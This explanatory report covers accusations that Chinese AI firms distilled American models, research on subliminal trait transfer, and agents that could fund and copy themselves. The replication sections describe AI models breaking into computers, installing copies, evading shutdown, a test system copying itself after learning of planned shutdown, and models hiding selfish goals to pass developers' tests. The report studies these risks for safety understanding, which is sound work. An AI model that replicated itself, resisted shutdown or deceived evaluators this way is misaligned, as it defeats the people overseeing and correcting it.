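OpenAI began to raise concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with China. OpenAI claimed in the memo, as quoted in The News, that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through disguised routes, and that employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined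 generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven developers based in China.

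| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
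| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

The September totals add up to about 190 million. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and no outside party has published a check of them. The company says it identified the developers through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and in Moonshot's case it found metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for this because it holds the logs, though the evidence sounds good. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that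 the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's AI progress, and Anthropic itself presented its February findings as a reason for restricting chips.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected and to grade other models' answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as Kimi's, while saving at least some of them for training. Anthropic could stop Moonshot from relaying requests by closing the accounts, but that wouldn't affect a model that had already learned from the saved answers.

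Some details support the idea that usefulness attracts imitators. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The companies also focused on what Claude was known for, such as programming and carrying out tasks with tools.

### Replies and countermeasures

The companies have said very little. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies the US government named in September responded to requests for comment, though The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier letter from Anthropic in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese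 firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

China's Commerce Ministry replied at greater length in a statement of 9 September. A translation appears in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the claims baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

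This last point has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needs a false account to use it. A stronger objection, which both Tom's Hardware and Computer Weekly mention, is that American developers trained on books and web pages without asking the authors. That makes it awkward for them to claim that learning from someone else's text is theft, though it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent. Fortune (2026) describes a debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

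The US government has mostly responded with warnings. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memo about industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and listed the models each had targeted. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them. They may have had evidence beyond what the companies gave them, but they have not shown it. China's Commerce Ministry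 threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that some of the suspects will be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it.

Tom's Hardware reports that the leading Western AI companies pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation. They can exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has also trained programs to recognise suspicious requests, and it can require users to prove their identity.

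All of this helps only when the distiller asks the questions itself, and a developer can instead buy transcripts of other people's conversations without ever querying the teacher model. Some services that resell access to Claude allegedly save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts, and Anthropic says SenseTime trained on data of this kind.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

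Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up things that seem to be absent from the answers it is trained on. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student was the same model without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

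In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had begun to give harmful answers after being trained to write insecure code. Its students were trained only on numbers, and the researchers had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The students still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the student have the shared starting weights and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change d. For any prompt, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step at learning rate η changes the student's weights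 by

s = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · s = η (Jd) · (Jd) = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the student started from different weights, the difference in outputs would mostly reflect things unrelated to d, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof covers one small step on full outputs, while the owl experiment used many steps on text alone, so the proof helps make sense of the result but doesn't fully explain it.

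Later research has largely confirmed the finding but narrowed it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect is real but varies with the trait, the task and the model. It was stronger in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and almost absent in a Ministral model from Mistral. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite colour often also became more likely to name a related colour, so a student may inherit something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself.

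The need for a shared base model has also held up fairly well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After training with an OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0%, and also named dogs and tigers less often. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

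Skills can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, had it answer general instructions unrelated to counting, and trained a student on those answers. The student's counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 44%. When training changed only one type of weight in both models, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%, so the student gained almost half of the teacher's advantage from text on other subjects. A Nemotron student with a different base from its teacher scored 9.5%, slightly below the 9.8% it scored without any training.

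It is still unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Beyond Owls* used LoRA, a common way of training an adapter, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to it. The calculation above doesn't require LoRA, but it doesn't show that the effect would be large without it. It is also hard to predict which traits will pass. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the strength of the teacher's preference explains only 12% to 44% of the variation in how traits rank for models that came from different random starts or saw their training data in a different order.

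DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train their own base models, so hidden traits of Claude or GPT probably don't reach them by this route. The risk is greater between models that share a base, such as when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, or when hobbyists train one Qwen derivative on another's answers. Filtering the training text may then be useless, because the traits aren't visible in it.

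### Does imitation count as reproduction?

Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher's answers, counts as copying in the loose sense in which Hendrycks speaks of retention, since the student resembles the teacher because of the teacher. It fits the stricter idea of a lineage poorly, because the student's weights come from elsewhere and it can have many teachers. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, which come from four different companies. That would make DeepSeek's next model something like a student of all four. A merged model also has several parents, but each parent's weights go into it.

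The distiller also chooses what to take. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions into versions that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. DeepSeek used Claude's skill with language to produce behaviour that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted. Breeders also select the traits they want, but a distiller can copy a few abilities and leave out most of the original model.

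Distillation can easily leave out a model's safeguards. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contain refusals, and a distiller interested in programming has no reason to collect any. Other safeguards, such as Anthropic's checks on requests and its bans on accounts, aren't in the model at all. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer. A developer can add its own safeguards to a distilled model. Anthropic also says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or computer-security tasks even when the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures for this.

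Protection can also affect which model others imitate. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to collect answers about computer security from Fable, its best generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less well protected. If that is right, Zhipu settled for less useful models because they were easier to copy.

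### How much of the rivals' progress does it explain?

The US agencies make the strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic wrote in February that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. China's foreign ministry credits self-reliance instead. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

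DeepSeek reports in its R1 paper that it used about 800,000 examples to turn Qwen and Llama models into capable reasoners. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are far fewer, though they include only what one company detected. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is only a seventh of what the Swiss team used to add images and sound to Apertus, but good answers to hard tasks are much more useful per token than ordinary text. Distillation on that scale could plausibly account for much of a model's skill at programming or using tools. It can't replace the base model, which someone must still train on trillions of tokens with their own chips and engineers.

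The agencies also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which helped make the company famous, excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek said when it published the number that it also excluded its earlier research and experiments, so the figure is a poor guide to what such a model costs to develop.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) as saying: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This would follow if a distilled model could only imitate its teacher. But a developer can train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from its own successes, and it may then surpass its teacher. Anthropic says some of the accused used Claude to grade answers for this kind of training.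 According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned that distilled models may appear to match the originals only on selected benchmarks, which would mean that the scores overstate how well they imitate the originals.

The accused companies could largely settle how much the collected answers matter by training the same base model with and without them, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic's newer restrictions may provide a cruder test. If the answers matter as much as the agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind once the companies can collect fewer of them. If the gap stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the companies might no longer need the answers or might be buying more transcripts.

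## Could an AI system earn the means to run copies of itself?

Distillation, like the other kinds of copying described so far, needs a person or a company to start it. Suppose instead that an agent sold useful work, paid for its own computing with the proceeds and set up further copies. Customers' demand for the work would then lead directly to more copies, even if nobody wanted the copies themselves.

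Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that AI systems could soon earn the means to run copies of themselves, and describe four levels of progress towards this. At the first level, where most agents are today, a person pays for everything and can stop the agent by ending the program or cancelling its accounts. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still runs in one place, so the company that hosts it can shut it down however much money it has. At the third, the agent sets up copies with other hosts faster than anyone removes them. At the fourth, it also changes its tools and strategy when conditions change. Qu and colleagues believe the necessary parts already exist, but concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

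### Weights, hardware, money and staying in operation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 tests called RepliBench for the skills a model would need to run copies of itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the tests cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access to it. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the same danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

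The weights are the hardest requirement for a closed model to meet. The developer could stop every instance of an agent running on Claude or GPT by closing the accounts it uses, no matter how much the agent had earned. The agent would have to steal its own weights to become independent of the developer.

This problem doesn't arise with an open-weight model, because an agent can download the weights as easily as a person can. However, in 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so the agent would be selling somewhat worse work than customers could get elsewhere.

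A small business could afford the hardware. Air and colleagues ran a capable model with 27 billion weights on a single data-centre chip. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting such a chip around the clock costs about $1,100 to $2,200 a month. An agent could spend less by renting one for only part of the day.

An agent would also have trouble paying the bill, because it has no legal identity and so can't easily open a bank account. Qu and colleagues expect it to use cryptocurrency, which some cloud and AI services accept. Otherwise it would need to borrow a person's account, which that person could take back.

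### How many copies an agent can afford

Whether a line of self-funding agents grows or dies out depends on how many copies each agent pays for before someone shuts it down:

copies per lifetime = months of operation × (monthly income − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a copy

Running costs here include everything on Qu and colleagues' list: the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns $900 a month, spends $600 on running costs and needs $1,000 to start a copy. If it lasts three months, it saves $900, enough for 0.9 copies. If it lasts four months, it saves $1,200, enough for 1.2. After ten generations, a population of 100 such agents would shrink to about 35 if each lasted three months, or grow to about 620 if each lasted four.

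A single agent can't buy a fraction of a copy. After four months it has bought one copy and has $200 left, and that copy only replaces the agent, which is about to disappear. The number of agents grows only if they pool their money, since five of them together have enough left over for a sixth copy. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer who shares a wallet with the agents can stop them by withdrawing the funds, but they still expect early systems to share money with their developers in some way, because this is how the developers would profit.

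Fairly small changes in the other figures can also reverse the result. All but one of the cases in this table assume four months of operation.

| Change | Monthly surplus | Copies per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 1.2 |
| The agent lasts only three months | $300 | 0.9 |
| A competitor forces its prices down by 10% | $210 | 0.84 |
| Identity checks raise the cost of a copy to $1,500 | $300 | 0.8 |
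| Computing gets cheaper and running cost falls to $300 | $600 | 2.4 |
| Running cost falls to $300 and prices fall by $300 too | $300 | 1.2 |

A 10% price cut reduces the number of copies by 30%, because the cut comes entirely out of the surplus. Competition from legitimate providers is therefore a serious obstacle. Any company can download the same open-weight model and sell the same work. If cheaper hardware lets it do the job for $500 a month, it can charge $550 and still profit, while the agent would lose $50 a month at that price. The company can also sign contracts, accept ordinary payments and give customers someone to complain to.

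Unlike a company, the agent would pay no salaries or dividends, so it could put its whole surplus into copies. It might also avoid taxes or take on illegal work that a company would refuse. But its copies would compete with one another as well as with everyone else. In the example, growth stops once the copies have driven the monthly income down from $900 to $850.

Shutdowns limit how many months an agent has to earn money. With a monthly surplus of $300 and a start-up cost of $1,000, each agent pays for 0.3 copies a month. If shutdowns remove a quarter of the agents each month, the average agent lasts four months and pays for 1.2 copies, so the number of agents grows. It shrinks if shutdowns remove more than 30% a month. This is Qu and colleagues' condition for the third level, that new copies must be added faster than agents are removed.

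A line of agents that grows on average can still die out early by chance. If copying and shutdowns happen at random at these rates, a line that starts with one agent has a 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 83%, chance of dying out, compared with under 3% for a line that starts with 20. A person who launches many agents at once is therefore much more dangerous than a single agent that gets loose.

### Tests of copying

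In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that some fairly ordinary models could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai et al., 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They gave 32 AI systems their own weights, a harness and the credentials for a second machine, and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and answered a greeting. Eleven of the systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times each. One of the eleven, which succeeded three times, had only about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer. The researchers tested only open-weight models.

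The experiment left out the hardest parts of the problem, which are getting a machine and keeping it. In 2026, Air and colleagues at the security research group Palisade Research tested part of this by requiring their agents to break into a second computer and then install a working model there. Some models refused the task in many of their runs. The reported success rates exclude those runs, but the last column of this table includes them.

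| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |

The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. Opus did not copy itself because it had no access to its own weights. Instead, it installed Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model that succeeded much less often at the same task. Any later copies would also be Qwen models. They would not depend on Anthropic, so closing the original account would not stop them.

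In another test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended it. Such chains were unreliable. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen model one step at a time, its success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. An agent with a 6% chance of success per attempt needs about 17 attempts in its lifetime to average one copy.

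These rates were also achieved against easy targets. The Decoder notes that the computers had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. In practice, an agent would have to find poorly protected machines with powerful enough chips. Palisade's online simulator assumes an unlimited supply of such machines and produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus, which the researchers call an upper limit. The simulator also seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the test ran on Qwen.

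A self-funding agent that broke into someone else's machine would have almost no running costs, because the victim would pay for the hardware. But it would probably not last long, since an owner is likely to notice when an expensive chip is suddenly busy all day.

AISI's results cover a wider range of skills. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and an agent would have to complete several in a row without being detected. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but worse at copying themselves and keeping their access.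 This may have changed, since Air and colleagues tested newer models.

None of these tests measures whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system noticed, while doing an unrelated task, that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. But they had constructed the scenario for this purpose. AISI wrote in its later report that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. A self-funding agent would not need to act spontaneously, because a person could tell it to make copies.

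OpenAI and Anthropic have given the ability to self-replicate less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its third level of safeguards.

### Building a descendant instead of copying a file

An agent could in principle train a new model instead of copying its weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write a 1,791-byte program that trains a tiny language model whose only task is to reproduce the program. Running the reproduced program trains the next model. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest had errors that stopped them from working. Five of the nine leading models Hintze asked could also write such a program, as could two larger open-weight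 ones.

These tiny models have about a million weights and can't do any work a customer would pay for. The method is far too expensive for a useful model. Hintze also studied a language model with 0.6 billion weights, one of the smallest available, and found that teaching a descendant would take billions of tokens and days of computing, and would pass on only part of the parent's knowledge. Copying the file costs almost nothing and preserves everything, so a self-funding agent would have every reason to copy the file instead.

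Hintze adds that a current large model could hardly spread in secret, because storing and running it takes so much hardware, though better chips and methods may change this. If an agent rents its machines openly, the hosting company can see the use but may have no reason to object as long as someone pays.

### Evidence of income

The best-known public attempt at a self-funding agent is Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced on 17 February 2026. In the announcement, reproduced by Bankless, Wen claimed to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". In the introduction to the code, Sigil defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously with no human operator, and says that it stops existing if it cannot pay.

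Two days later, TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarised an interview in which Wen described thousands of agents already running on their own. He said they were competing to make money on prediction markets and by selling online software, and were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The summary doesn't include their earnings, and the spending isn't evidence of income because the money could equally have come from people funding the agents. As Bankless points out, an agent that runs at intervals to look for work pays for the model every time, whether or not it finds any.

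*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post under the name of one of these agents, Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, with about $7.61 of credit remaining. A person may have written or edited the post. The balance doesn't show how much of the money came from customers and how much from whoever set the agent up. There seems to be no independent record of any Automaton's income.

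Even a profitable Automaton on Conway Cloud would have reached only Qu and colleagues' second level. Sigil wrote about buying more servers for the service, so the project owns at least some of the machines and could switch the agents off. The project can also sell computing to the agents even if none of them ever makes a profit.

The blog samiopenlife gives a more detailed account of an unrelated agent's finances. The agent spent $2,370 in 79 days, or $30 a day, and earned $50. One website suspended its account without giving a reason, another limited how often it could post, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. By about day 40 it had no working source of income. This account is also unverified, though the poor results presumably make it less likely to be an invented success story. In the formula, the agent's income is about $19 a month and its running cost is $900, so it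 could not have paid for a copy however long it ran.

Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would have earned close to the $900 a month in the example. But the $200 is revenue before costs, and a website that pays for posts can change its rules once machines start producing thousands of them. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects and reported a success rate of 2.5% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

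Anthropic provides one of the few comparisons of income with cost, although the income would have come from theft. It had two models from 2025 search 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, for unknown flaws. In a simulation, each model found ways to take $3,694, and running GPT-5 cost $3,476. That leaves $218, so earning $1,000 for a copy would take nearly five such searches, each with new flawed contracts to find. Newer models may do better, but the people who write the contracts can also use them to find and fix flaws.

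An agent that loses money can keep running if someone likes it enough to cover its losses. The agent on samiopenlife ran for 79 days because somebody covered all but $50 of its costs, and Automaton's early users may also have covered their agents' costs. Such agents could become numerous without ever covering their own costs, but their number would depend on how many people were willing to support one.

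## Does selection by users keep AI systems under human control?

AI systems still depend on people to pay for them and copy them, and some writers conclude from this that the systems will turn out much as people want. Hendrycks also assumes that AI systems depend on customers, but he expects competition to produce selfish systems that people can't control. Two philosophers answered him in 2025, three scientists objected to their answer in April 2026, and the debate has continued since.

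### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals. The mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

Something similar could happen between companies. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more. The first firm then has to relax its rules or lose business. Firms also stop checking an agent's work after months without a mistake, since checking costs money. Eventually AI systems help develop their own successors, and people lose influence over the next generation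 too. Hendrycks argues that a careful developer can't prevent this because less careful ones will outcompete it.

His evidence comes mainly from the history of AI, in which each step brought more capable systems that people understood less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its strategy in the same way. Developers of large language models then discovered some of their models' abilities only after release.

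That is a trend towards opacity, though, and opaque systems needn't be selfish. Whether breaking the law is profitable is also a question of fact, because fines and lost customers can cost a firm more than it gains. Hendrycks illustrates this step with a story that he labels as fictional. The argument also starts with a definition of "selfish" that is too broad to support its alarming conclusion. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, without any intent. In that sense selfish AI may already be common, but this gives no reason to expect systems that deceive people or resist being switched off.

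### Dogs, cats and control over reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and killed or did not breed dogs that attacked people. This selection produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a definition that covers all selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody does the choosing.

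Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models. If developers discard systems that seem to deceive people or seek power, systems with those traits will be less likely to have successors.

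The argument also draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring differ from their parents in small ways, and traits pass only from parent to child. AI is a less clear case because engineers redesign systems, companies borrow from one another, and, most importantly, the people who select the systems can look ahead, though imperfectly.

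A domesticated system need not be safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would have complete control over their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this point, and it limits how reassuring their argument can be. Their argument addresses one route to disaster, in which AI systems grow more selfish over generations because selfish systems leave more copies. People could still build dangerous systems on purpose or by mistake.

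A clever system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness until it has passed their tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to want to hide this, so selection can't have made it selfish. Selection could explain the trait only if each generation became slightly more selfish while the designers failed to react. They are right about what selection would explain. However, a system that got an unwanted goal by accident during training could still survive selection by hiding it, and the harm to people could be just as serious.

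Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition needn't make technology more dangerous, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The paper also considers two ways AI differs: it has so many uses that nobody can list all the possible failures in advance, and engineers don't fully understand how the models work. Another difference is that AI failures can be harder to notice. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but someone who gets bad advice from an agreeable chatbot may never find out that it was bad, and so has no reason to switch to a competitor.

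### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone controlling it. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these correspond to his own terms, domestication and going feral.

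Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, was an ecosystem of small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody specified what the programs should be good at. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, but all of them stayed inside the simulation.

A more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves programming agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because success depends mostly on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. People did set those criteria, but nobody approves each new agent once the program is running, so they control it only through their choice of tests and their ability to stop it. If the tests reward something their designers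 didn't intend, the agents may go through many generations before anyone notices.

Müller and his co-authors mainly object that the comparison with animals is too comforting. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which didn't affect how well people could control them. People select AI systems for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what let people control animals in the first place. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than before. He argues that a wish to survive or dominate doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

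The chess example shows that a system can be extremely good at a task without having goals beyond it. It is weaker evidence about agents that write software and use online accounts, because a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong reasons to build systems that understand their own situation. How such systems will behave is an empirical question that the record of animal breeding can't answer.

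A second objection is that Boudry's argument assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model. His critics say that thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors therefore shape what spreads, which makes the process more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require central control. No central programme produced medieval crops or most breeds of dog. He adds that a single type of AI is less likely to take over everywhere if people want different things.

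Much of this disagreement is about which words to use. On Hugging Face, thousands of people decide what to copy, and nobody controls the overall result. Boudry stresses the first fact and his critics the second. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's term for cases in between, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Most users of AI probably select in this way. This doesn't settle whether they would approve of the outcome, and the point about variety holds only if they want different things.

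Müller and his co-authors also argue that selection continues after a developer has finished with a model. The developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and attackers for whatever gets past filters. Boudry agrees that this can do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. The comparison weakens his case, because smokers chose cigarettes and companies made more of the kinds that sold, yet this did not keep smokers in control of the result.

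### What users select for

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, two other writers expect selection by customers to be mostly benign. They argue that organisms die without food and water, so evolution gave them a drive to look after themselves, and competition for resources gave many animals a drive to dominate. A language model doesn't maintain itself, since data centre staff keep the power on, and its goals come from users' requests. People keep the technologies that satisfy them, so selection should make AI submissive and flattering instead of domineering. They see the danger in chatbots that confirm people's delusions, and they cite reports of psychosis and suicide.

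The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar view in the Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He thinks selection by satisfied customers rewards both usefulness and flattery. He contrasts this with mate choice, where a taste for unfaithful men can spread among women even though it hurts them, because their sons may also be unfaithful and father many children. He sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. His main exception is armies, which may want models that are good at killing people. Armies also want extreme obedience, and he thinks the risk therefore comes from the people who give the orders, so he would welcome a larger consumer market as a counterweight.

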